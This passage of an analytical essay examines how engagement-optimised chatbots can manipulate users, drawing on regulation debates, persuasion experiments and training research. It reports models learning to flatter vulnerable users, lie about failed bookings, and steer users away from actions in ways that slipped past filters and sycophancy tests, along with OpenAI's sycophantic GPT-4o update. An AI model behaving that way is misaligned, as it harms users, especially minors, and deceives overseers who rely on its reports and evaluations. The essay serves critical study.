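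OpenAI's stated aims are some reason to think that the company wants the same thing as an adult who uses ChatGPT to understand her lab results. They are weaker evidence about a lonely fourteen-year-old, for whom coming back every day may be the problem. They are not evidence about other companies' products, such as the companion apps that Common Sense Media found messaging users who had stayed away.

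### Old alarms and new rules

Ambrose writes that every wave of new technology sets off a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and that people had similar fears about television, video games and social media. She objects in particular to comparisons with cigarettes, because every brand of tobacco harms children with the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another. She also says that current research doesn't support calling chatbot use an addiction.

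The history is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing a warning, but it doesn't show whether this one is true. People also disagree about the history itself. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told senators in written testimony that a lack of regulation had allowed social media platforms to harm vulnerable young people. Prinstein (2025) argued that there is no need to wait for long-term studies of AI, because decades of research on adolescent development have already identified its urgent risks.

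*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia Division of Legislative Services for the state's legislature, found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, partly because the technology is so new. It also found growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with such harm. The scarcity of causal evidence counts against confident claims that chatbots are addicting a generation. It matters less for the charge of manipulation, because a chatbot can manipulate one child on one evening without having an effect that a population study would detect.

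EFF's main concern is the proposed remedy, a Senate bill to keep minors away from AI companions. *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) argued that an early version might count a homework helper that says "good question", or a shop's chatbot that apologises for a late parcel, as a companion, and that companies facing heavy fines would shut teenagers out. Lawmakers then narrowed the definition but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF still objects that adults would have to prove their age with financial records or similar data, which thieves could steal. ITIF makes a related complaint in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and says that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or even therapists.

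These are serious drawbacks, and many of them would affect adults. But EFF itself calls the concerns behind the bill "real" and says that some AI systems have had troubling interactions with minors. It wants privacy laws that cover everyone and enforcement against bad actors. Someone could agree with everything EFF says about age checks and still think the good-night reply manipulated a child.

The argument about costs affects how broadly a rule should define manipulation. A ban on "emotional interaction" would cover even a polite homework helper, while a ban on telling users that a chatbot will be lonely would cover far less. If the narrower ban applied to everyone, companies wouldn't need to check users' ages. But adults who enjoy a clingy fictional character would lose it unless the rule exempted fiction, and exempting fiction only for adults would bring back the age checks.

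Age matters within childhood too. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about other bills, EFF (2026) said that families expect different things of an 8-year-old, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. It opposed a proposal to offer parents a full record of their teenagers' conversations. Ambrose has a similar worry about teenagers who ask a chatbot about things they feel unsafe raising at home, such as their sexuality or health. EFF also noted that a 17-year-old doesn't need government-mandated parental permission to borrow a library book, and thought she shouldn't need it to ask an AI assistant the same question. The comparison is a strong argument for letting her ask, but it doesn't extend to a chatbot that pleads with her to stay after she has her answer, because library books don't do that.

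## How designing for engagement differs from persuasion

A company that wants a user's time only needs her to stay. It doesn't need her to believe anything, as it would if it were trying to convince her of something. Many people would still call it persuasion when a chatbot pleads with a girl to stay. Lachman (2026) discusses guilt appeals at goodbye alongside personalised advertising and reminders to take medicine in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, and says that persuasion is "often the point" of technology.

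### What each one aims at

A persuader wants someone to accept a claim or do something, and offers grounds for it, which may be bad. A father who tells his daughter to stop chatting because she has a test is persuading her, and so is a salesman who says a car has had one careful owner when it has had four. Only the father is using rational persuasion, because the salesman relies on the buyer not finding out the truth.

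A designer who optimises for engagement chooses a quantity to measure, T, such as minutes, messages or return visits. She then trains, tests or selects the chatbot so that the average of T rises. In symbols, she prefers the reply with the highest E[T | reply], which is the average of T among users who receive that reply. If T is extra minutes, we can split the average into two parts:

E[T | reply] = (share who stay with good reason × their average minutes) + (share who stay without good reason × their average minutes)

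E[T] measures only how long a boy is expected to stay, not why, so a minute in which he finally understands covalent bonds adds as much as one in which he feels too guilty to leave.

Persuasion and engagement design can overlap, because "persuasion" describes how an influence works, while "optimising for engagement" describes how somebody chose it. A designer who optimises for time spent chatting will end up with persuasive replies wherever those keep users chatting longest. Somebody could also optimise for persuasion by rewarding a chatbot for how far it shifts people's opinions. Like time spent chatting, that score wouldn't measure whether the chatbot's reasons were any good.

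### Four differences

Persuaders make a claim that the other person can dispute. If a chatbot tells a girl that one more practice question will help with her test, she can answer that she has already done ten. If it tells her "I'll be lonely," she can doubt that a chatbot gets lonely. But many ways of holding attention make no claim. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that steers people into a lengthy video series. By the ninth episode, a viewer may be watching mainly because she has already watched eight, and she has no claim to dispute because nobody told her the ninth was worth watching.

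Romance can also keep people in a conversation without giving them an argument for staying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, and people who are enjoying a romance would probably talk for longer anyway. But if romantic messages do prolong conversations, a system that selects for length will favour them.

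The second difference is that honest persuasion usually still works when the persuader discloses its purpose. A charity worker can say, "I'm telling you this because I hope you'll donate," and be no less persuasive. A chatbot that added "I say this because it stops people leaving" to its guilt trip would probably keep fewer users. Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test relies on a similar idea.

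However, some dubious influence remains strong even when disclosed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, at random, then had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose a book from it. When a search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to talk people into them. A warning and a clear "Sponsored" label lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

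Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and the researchers offered this choice again after revealing everything. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Some people evidently changed their minds, but most of those who had kept their book still did. This could mean that the chatbot had given them decent reasons, or that telling people about an influence does little to undo it.

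Klenk gives an example that supports the second possibility. Zaire, an online marketing expert who has decided not to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Zaire hasn't assented, but nobody has forced or threatened her, so she fits neither category.

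Telling people they are talking to an AI may even backfire. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that it doesn't stop them from becoming attached to the chatbot, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust. The labels also don't tell users why a chatbot has just said that it will be lonely.

The third difference is whether the effort stops when there are no good reasons left. If the father learns that the test isn't until Thursday, he no longer has much of a case for an early night, and he will drop it if he cares about reasons. A chatbot selected for how many minutes people spend with it has no such stopping point. At one in the morning, when it has nothing useful left to add, it still scores higher if it keeps the girl typing.

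Engagement design differs from persuasion by people who care about reasons, but many persuaders don't care about them, and a chatbot instructed to win may not either. In one condition of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a chatbot, the chatbot took the position that feminism had gone too far. It responded to the reasoning of 91.7% of users who agreed with that position, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. It also hedged and changed the subject more often than in the other conditions.

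People usually know what a persuader wants. As Lachman says, we recognise the profit motive behind a billboard or a used-car salesman, and we can walk away. He contrasts them with a chatbot that a hospital provides to an exhausted nurse. She has told it about her divorce and debts, and she asks it whether to take extra shifts at a reduced rate. She can't tell whether the answer serves her or the hospital.

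A companion chatbot raises the same doubt about the user's time. Krook worries about cases where the user wants emotional support while the system serves a company's profits. Most teenagers presumably know that apps are designed to hold their attention, but that doesn't tell them whether a particular reply is meant to keep them chatting. Even in the bookshop experiment, where the unlabelled chatbot promoted particular titles, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering.

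### Three replies to "good night"

A hypothetical example shows what an engagement score leaves out. A company tests three replies to pupils who say good night to its chatbot before a chemistry test. It sends each reply to 1,000 pupils, and everyone who stays keeps chatting for 20 minutes. The next day, the company asks those who stayed whether they are glad they did.

| Reply | Stayed | Glad later | Sorry later | Average extra minutes, E[T] |
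|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell: "Good night, and good luck tomorrow." | 5% (50 pupils) | 40 | 10 | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 |
| Useful last point: "Good night. Diagrams earn most of the marks, if you want to try one." | 12% (120 pupils) | 96 | 24 | 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 |
| Guilt trip: "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." | 30% (300 pupils) | 60 | 240 | 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 |

The guilt trip easily wins on the engagement score, and would win even if all 300 pupils were sorry, because the score uses only the second and last columns.

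To rank the replies sensibly, the company has to subtract the number of pupils who were sorry from the number who were glad. This gives 30 for the plain farewell, 72 for the useful last point and −180 for the guilt trip. Counting only the glad pupils would still put the useful last point first, with 96, but it would rank the guilt trip above the plain farewell, by 60 to 40, because the guilt trip keeps so many pupils that a few are bound to enjoy themselves.

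A score based on longer-term use would sometimes correct the problem by itself, as a company might argue, because annoyed users leave. Suppose each pupil who regrets staying uses the chatbot for x fewer minutes over the next month. The guilt trip then scores 6 − 0.24x and the useful last point 2.4 − 0.024x, so the useful last point wins once x exceeds about 17 minutes. If those pupils use the chatbot as much as before, x is zero and the guilt trip still wins. A lonely pupil who has come to depend on the chatbot may be especially likely to keep using it despite the regret.

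Measuring over a longer period has its own danger. Carroll and colleagues note that large platforms have considered long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. They point out that a system can't get somebody addicted with a single recommendation, but one that optimises over many steps could shift a person gradually. That shift would also be harder to detect, because no single message need look bad.

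As a more direct remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month and, afterwards, whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers would show roughly which uses people are glad of and which they regret. They would be imperfect, since a pupil might be glad of a chat that lowered her mark, and a company has an interest in ignoring answers that would reduce use. But researchers do treat enjoyment and engagement as separate. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), for instance, tested whether manipulative farewells keep people talking without increasing their enjoyment.

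### Whether people check what persuades them

Persuasion looks good in this comparison partly because we have been imagining a girl who weighs each reason she hears. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots persuade when they try to. The paper, first titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* when it appeared in June, reports four experiments in which AI or human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people across 18,978 text conversations.

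In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI models to persuade by providing information, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

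The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, as well as the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 contestants. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than the non-political chat did, but the AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than theirs. The AI also beat the tournament's best performers by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

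In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI's main advantage in the policy conversations seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers used the AI to coach debaters it had beaten, and when they also limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than those debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

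This experiment also shows a difference between persuasion and engagement. Conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges with the limited AI and 6.5 with the unlimited one, but the unlimited one shifted opinions by 4.2 points more.

All those claims could be checked, but there is little sign that participants checked them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the averages of 13 groups and found that the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. The software also ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes, which left participants little time to look up 37 claims.

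So the information seems to have persuaded people, but not through their ability to tell whether it was true, which makes this at best an imperfect case of rational persuasion. Participants did receive claims they could dispute, unlike someone responding to a cliffhanger or a nightly streak. However, the evidence about accuracy is correlational, and someone who hears a false claim from a confident stranger may reasonably believe it without being able to test it.

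The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers surveyed participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable. One conversation may therefore matter much less than a habit of nightly ones, and a chatbot that brings people back has more chances to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect. All their participants were adults, and the persuaders were strangers to them, so the results don't show how much a companion could influence a fourteen-year-old who has confided in it for months.

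### Where the categories cross

Persuasion can be manipulative even when every statement is true. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes, which makes flying seem more dangerous than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a milder version of this worry about food labels, since even accurate nutritional information may steer shoppers towards choosing by health instead of taste. A chatbot could manipulate a boy who is angry with his parents in a similar way, by accurately repeating only the worst things he has told it about them.

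Holding someone's attention can also be innocent. A novelist who ends a chapter with a knock at the door wants you to read the next one, but she offers no argument for doing so. This is innocent because you picked up the book to be absorbed and, with luck, the next chapter is worth reading. If every chapter ended that way and none of the mysteries had an answer, you might stay up late to finish the book and feel cheated. Her technique would look the same, but it would no longer serve your reason for reading.

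Software that people choose for its influence can be innocent for a similar reason. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises to help her learn. It has to change what she believes about maths to be useful, and she can meaningfully consent to that change. A designer could reasonably measure how long she practises, provided he doesn't prefer a version that keeps her practising by making her feel stupid.

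### When engagement design becomes manipulation

On the intent view, engagement design becomes manipulation when someone intends to keep users by faulty means. In the example of the three farewells, the manager meets this condition if she sees that the guilt trip works best because pupils feel bad about leaving, and releases it for that reason. If she looks only at the percentages, she doesn't meet it. She could still be a manipulator on a looser version of the view, such as Baron's, but only if she was reckless about the method.

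On the influence view, designing for engagement becomes manipulation when a reply keeps people by bypassing their reasoning and is in the product partly because it has that effect. The guilt trip meets both conditions, assuming that guilt kept most of the 300 pupils from leaving and that the reply won the test because it kept them. The reply offering a useful last point wouldn't be manipulative even if it had won the test, because it would have won by giving pupils a reason to stay.

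The carelessness view sets the lowest bar for manipulation. It counts any company that chooses replies by E[T] alone as manipulative, whichever reply wins, because the company ignores reasons when it chooses. The company could avoid this if, before comparing minutes, it rejected every reply that gives pupils no reason to stay. That would exclude the guilt trip from the test, and the useful last point would win with 12%.

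## How training can produce manipulation that nobody intended

In the example of the three farewells, someone at the company wrote "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely" for a test. Real chatbots generate their own replies, and employees never read most of them. Training can still make a line like this common, even if the company's staff would be embarrassed to see it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest checking four things in such a case: whether the behaviour would raise the system's reward in training (incentives), whether the system produces it for its effects (functional intent), how unaware the person is of what the system is doing to her (covertness), and whether it leaves her worse off (harm). The answers needn't agree. For example, a model with randomly set parameters could in principle write a perfect guilt trip by chance, with no incentive behind it.

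Harm is hard to establish because it requires a comparison. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. So we should compare the girl's night with the night she would have had after a plain farewell, not with how she felt at nine o'clock. The comparison is much harder for effects that build up over a year, since teenagers change a good deal in that time anyway.

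### When it pays to change the user

To find incentives, researchers draw causal influence diagrams. These have one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for features of the world, and a third for whatever training rewards, with arrows running from causes to effects. If a company rewards long conversations, part of the diagram for the good-night reply looks like this:

reply → how the girl feels about leaving → messages she sends → reward

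The system has an incentive to influence her feelings if its reply affects them and they affect its reward, as happens here. Suppose the company instead based the reward on a second model's check of each reply against written rules, and that model had no information about what she did next. The reply would still affect her, but her feelings would not affect the reward, so changing them would not increase it.

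The diagram shows that changing her pays, and leaves open whether guilt or a good chemistry explanation pays better.

The period over which training counts reward also matters. Suppose a boy writes that his friends have gone to the cinema without him. The chatbot could suggest that he message one of them, or it could say that nobody understands him as well as it does. With invented numbers, the first reply gets 12 messages from him tonight and 10 on each of the next 29 nights. The second gets 10 tonight but 14 on each later night, because he comes to rely on the chatbot. If training rewards only tonight's messages, it favors the first reply by 12 to 10. If it rewards messages on all thirty nights, it favors the second by 416 to 302. In the diagram, counting the later nights adds an arrow from tonight's reply to the boy's state tomorrow, and another from his state to tomorrow's reward.

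A system may still never act on an incentive. Training can produce a strategy that is good enough without finding a better one. If a model never says during training that it will be lonely, the software cannot reinforce that statement.

Designers can try to remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do to people or penalising it heavily for influencing them. They can also try to hide the incentive by training the system as if its replies had no effect on the user. Both approaches have drawbacks. For instance, a heavy penalty on influence would also penalise a chatbot for teaching chemistry.

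### Four routes

A chatbot can pick up manipulation by imitating its training text, like the one that copied its lonely line from romance fiction. This can happen even when training doesn't reward influence, so looking only at what training rewards would miss it. Engineers can't easily filter such lines out of the text, because manipulation is often subtle.

User feedback creates the path in the diagram, because a thumbs-up depends on how the user feels when she clicks. Feedback from hired raters has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues discuss the suggestion that raters' approval of confident answers has led language models to sound authoritative even when they are wrong.

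Choosing which version of a chatbot to release can select for manipulation even if no version was trained for engagement. Suppose engineers build ten versions that happen to differ slightly in how clingy they are. The company releases the one that most people come back to and builds the next ten from it. After a few rounds the chatbot may be quite clingy, much as a breeder can produce a floppy-eared dog without knowing any genetics. Even if training scored only single replies, a test that counts return visits over a month rewards whatever brings people back during that month.

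The last route is through characters that users write. People pick the ones they enjoy, or can't leave alone, and the resulting conversations can become training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handled this for the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta let no single character supply more than 3% of the conversations chosen for training. This keeps one jealous boyfriend character from dominating the data, but thirty such characters could still supply 90% of it. Meta also made its models better at staying in character, reducing the rate at which they broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%. Most users presumably wanted this, but a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also play a possessive character more faithfully.

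### Why a few users can be worth targeting

One might expect user feedback to protect people from flattery, since most of them dislike it. Suppose an honest reply earns an average score of 0.6 from everyone. Flattery earns 0.9 from a susceptible 2% of users and 0.3 from the rest. (These numbers are invented too.) A chatbot could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average score |
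|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Flatter only the susceptible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

Most users dislike flattery, so training won't produce a chatbot that flatters everyone, but this doesn't protect the 2% who like it. Training that maximizes the score will produce a chatbot that flatters those users and is honest with everyone else.

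The company would hardly notice, because the average score rises by only 0.006. If the score is the share of replies that get a thumbs-up, reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 100,000 ratings of each version. Training can pick up the advantage of flattery more easily because it works on individual conversations, and among susceptible users flattery scores 0.3 higher than honesty.

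The weakest part of the argument is that the model has to recognise these users to target them. If a user has a probability q of being susceptible, flattering her scores 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 0.6 only when q is more than one half. With 2% of users susceptible, the model would need a cue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. One message probably won't provide that, though months of personal conversations might. If other users only mildly dislike flattery and give it 0.55 instead of 0.3, the average exceeds 0.6 once q passes about one in seven.

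### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce this strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They had about 128,000 opening situations, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them.

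The situations were of four kinds: therapy-style talks about problems such as gambling, requests to book tickets, questions about whether to try something harmful, and political questions. At first, every simulated user rewarded the wrong things, and the model began behaving harmfully within a few rounds. The booking software always failed, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. In one therapy-style talk, it praised a pharmacist's plan to fund her lottery habit by selling medicine from her pharmacy.

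The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of users now rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habits, and these users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage bad habits in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite replies to two people who differed only in their character traits.

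A profile that all but labels a user gullible is a very strong cue, so Williams and colleagues ran further versions with less obvious cues, in which half the users were susceptible. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the two groups opened with identical messages, the model had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others. We would expect such rates from a model that is often unsure which kind of user it is talking to. But with half the users susceptible, the model needed far less evidence about each one than it would with 2%, so these versions don't show that it could identify a small minority from faint clues.

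Two remedies did worse than the researchers had expected. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though they made up 75% of the training data in some runs. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, which the filter was worse at catching. The researchers had even instructed the filter that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

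Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its misbehavior. Models that had received the extra safety examples sometimes scored better than before, although they still misbehaved in therapy-style conversations.

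Williams and colleagues also let models write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, so a reader would rarely have found a stated intent to manipulate. The researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they warn that it may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as simulated users who tried something harmful and were always pleased with the result. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models trained on approval learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. They also think users are easier to exploit than hired raters, because users tell the model about themselves, while it generally has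 no information about the rater who will score it.

In the experiment, training over conversations of up to ten turns should have given the model more incentive and room to manipulate users, but it was so unstable that it produced no more harm than training over one or two turns. Williams and colleagues expect training over longer conversations to produce more harm once training methods improve.

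### Engagement as a goal with real users

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, had already reported trying to increase engagement among its actual users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a model they had trained further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. Nobody had to label the replies by hand, because a reply counted as engaging if, for example, the user sent at least two more messages.

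For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one that a second model scored highest. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same. Conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without this selection. In a separate month-long test, the most successful scoring model gave high scores to replies that users were likely to answer without first asking the chatbot to try again. Using it raised the share of new users still active on day 30 by about 30%.

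Selecting replies in this way can considerably change how a chatbot behaves. Suppose a model trained on novels produces a guilt trip in 2% of its candidate farewells, and the scoring model always gives guilt trips the highest score. With four candidates, users would see a guilt trip in about 8% of farewells, which is the chance that at least one candidate contains one (1 − 0.98⁴). With sixteen candidates, they would see one in about 28%. Irvine and colleagues tried sixteen, which lengthened conversations further, but settled on four because extra candidates cost money and slow the chatbot down.

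They didn't test for guilt trips, and their results don't show that the chosen replies were manipulative. They assumed that people keep talking because they are enjoying themselves. Some of their own results suggest that it isn't so simple. Scoring replies only by whether the conversation continued lengthened conversations by 24% but raised day-30 retention by just 12%. Scoring them by whether users accepted the reply without asking for another lengthened conversations by only 4%, yet raised retention by 25%. So the replies that best kept people talking in one sitting weren't the ones that best brought them back. (The paper is plainly a draft, with an "X" where some of the numbers should be, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

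Meta has since done similar work on a much larger scale. In the character project, Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement and compared new models with old ones in week-long tests. Seven of the eight models they released increased engagement, and the best raised their measure of its depth by 19.4%. They were wary of training directly on users' behaviour because they found it noisy. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies partly by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether a user would reply within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, were used only to choose examples for further training. This makes it harder for a model to exploit one user's quirks, but the annotators still looked for engaging replies, and the company still tested each new model by how much people used it.

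Another Meta team trained its general assistant on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The team chose this signal partly because people who sent more of them were more likely to return in their second week. It built a model to predict Love reactions and combined the model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on the Love score raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised them by 28%. The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly.

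When training strongly rewarded Love reactions, the chatbot also began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" It had learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart when they do. Nobody at Meta wrote these affectionate farewells, but the chatbot used them because they got a response, which meets one of the influence view's two conditions. It is doubtful that they got around anyone's reasoning, since most people can presumably tell that an assistant's love is a figure of speech.

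Han and colleagues treated this as a problem of balancing rewards. Replies that users loved also tended to be helpful, but Love conflicted with safety, partly because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the worst examples out of the training data made little difference, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to limit Love's influence. The smaller weight reduced helpfulness slightly and the larger one reduced it more. Safety still fell by a similar amount with both, so the remedy only reduced the damage. It also relied on averages, in which harm to a small group of users would barely show.

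Rewarding persuasion directly has similar effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, solely for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. The models used over 25% more misaligned strategies, such as coercion and exploiting the listener's weaknesses, and made more than four times as many fabrications per game. The researchers did not reward lying itself, but fabrications evidently helped to shift beliefs.

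### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, overly agreeable. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to make it less agreeable, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

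OpenAI published the first of its two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy down.

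A simple calculation shows how such a mixture can tip over. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total, honesty wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up half, flattery wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The switch comes at about 43%, and an engineer who raised the share from 20% to 40% would still see honesty ahead. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

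The company also described how the update got past its checks. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

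For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this and other events. They report that engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought that HH praised people too much and did too much to keep conversations going. The team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

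The newspaper's account fits OpenAI's, which lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure. But if HH won partly because people returned to it, short-term feedback was only part of the problem. In that case, training made the model more flattering and OpenAI then selected it by comparing versions, so two of the routes worked together. The promise to weight long-term satisfaction may not help much if the company judges satisfaction by whether people return.

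These accounts contain no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people into bad decisions. The man with the soggy cereal wasn't manipulated, since he was joking. Someone who left a job because ChatGPT had called a poor business plan brilliant would have a much better case for saying she was manipulated. On Noggle's account, she would have acted on a mistake caused by the praise. On the influence view, it would matter that praise had become common partly because people clicked on it.

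OpenAI described the version it rolled back to as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts told the newspaper that it was safer. Some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end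 of the year. The pressure that had favoured HH was still there, though this doesn't show that OpenAI went on to choose a model for its flattery.

HH lasted only a few days because it flattered everybody, including people who found the flattery ridiculous and said so publicly. A version that flattered only the 2% who liked it would have given the other 98% no flattery to complain about.

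## What tests of released chatbots have found

ChatGPT's users noticed HH's flattery within days. To find less obvious behaviour, researchers send chatbots scripted messages, or recruit people to talk to them and measure what changes. Either method can help show whether a reply is manipulative under at least one of the accounts above, and experiments with people can also show whether it affects what they do. People outside a company have a much harder time telling whether its chatbot replies as it does because such replies keep people talking, which they would need to know to apply the influence view.

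### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors, comes closest to testing the good-night reply. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since anyone can just close the app. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did. A chatbot that pleads when users say goodbye would therefore do so in a minority of conversations, but more often in long ones.

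They then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o made casual conversation for four exchanges and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 answers from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

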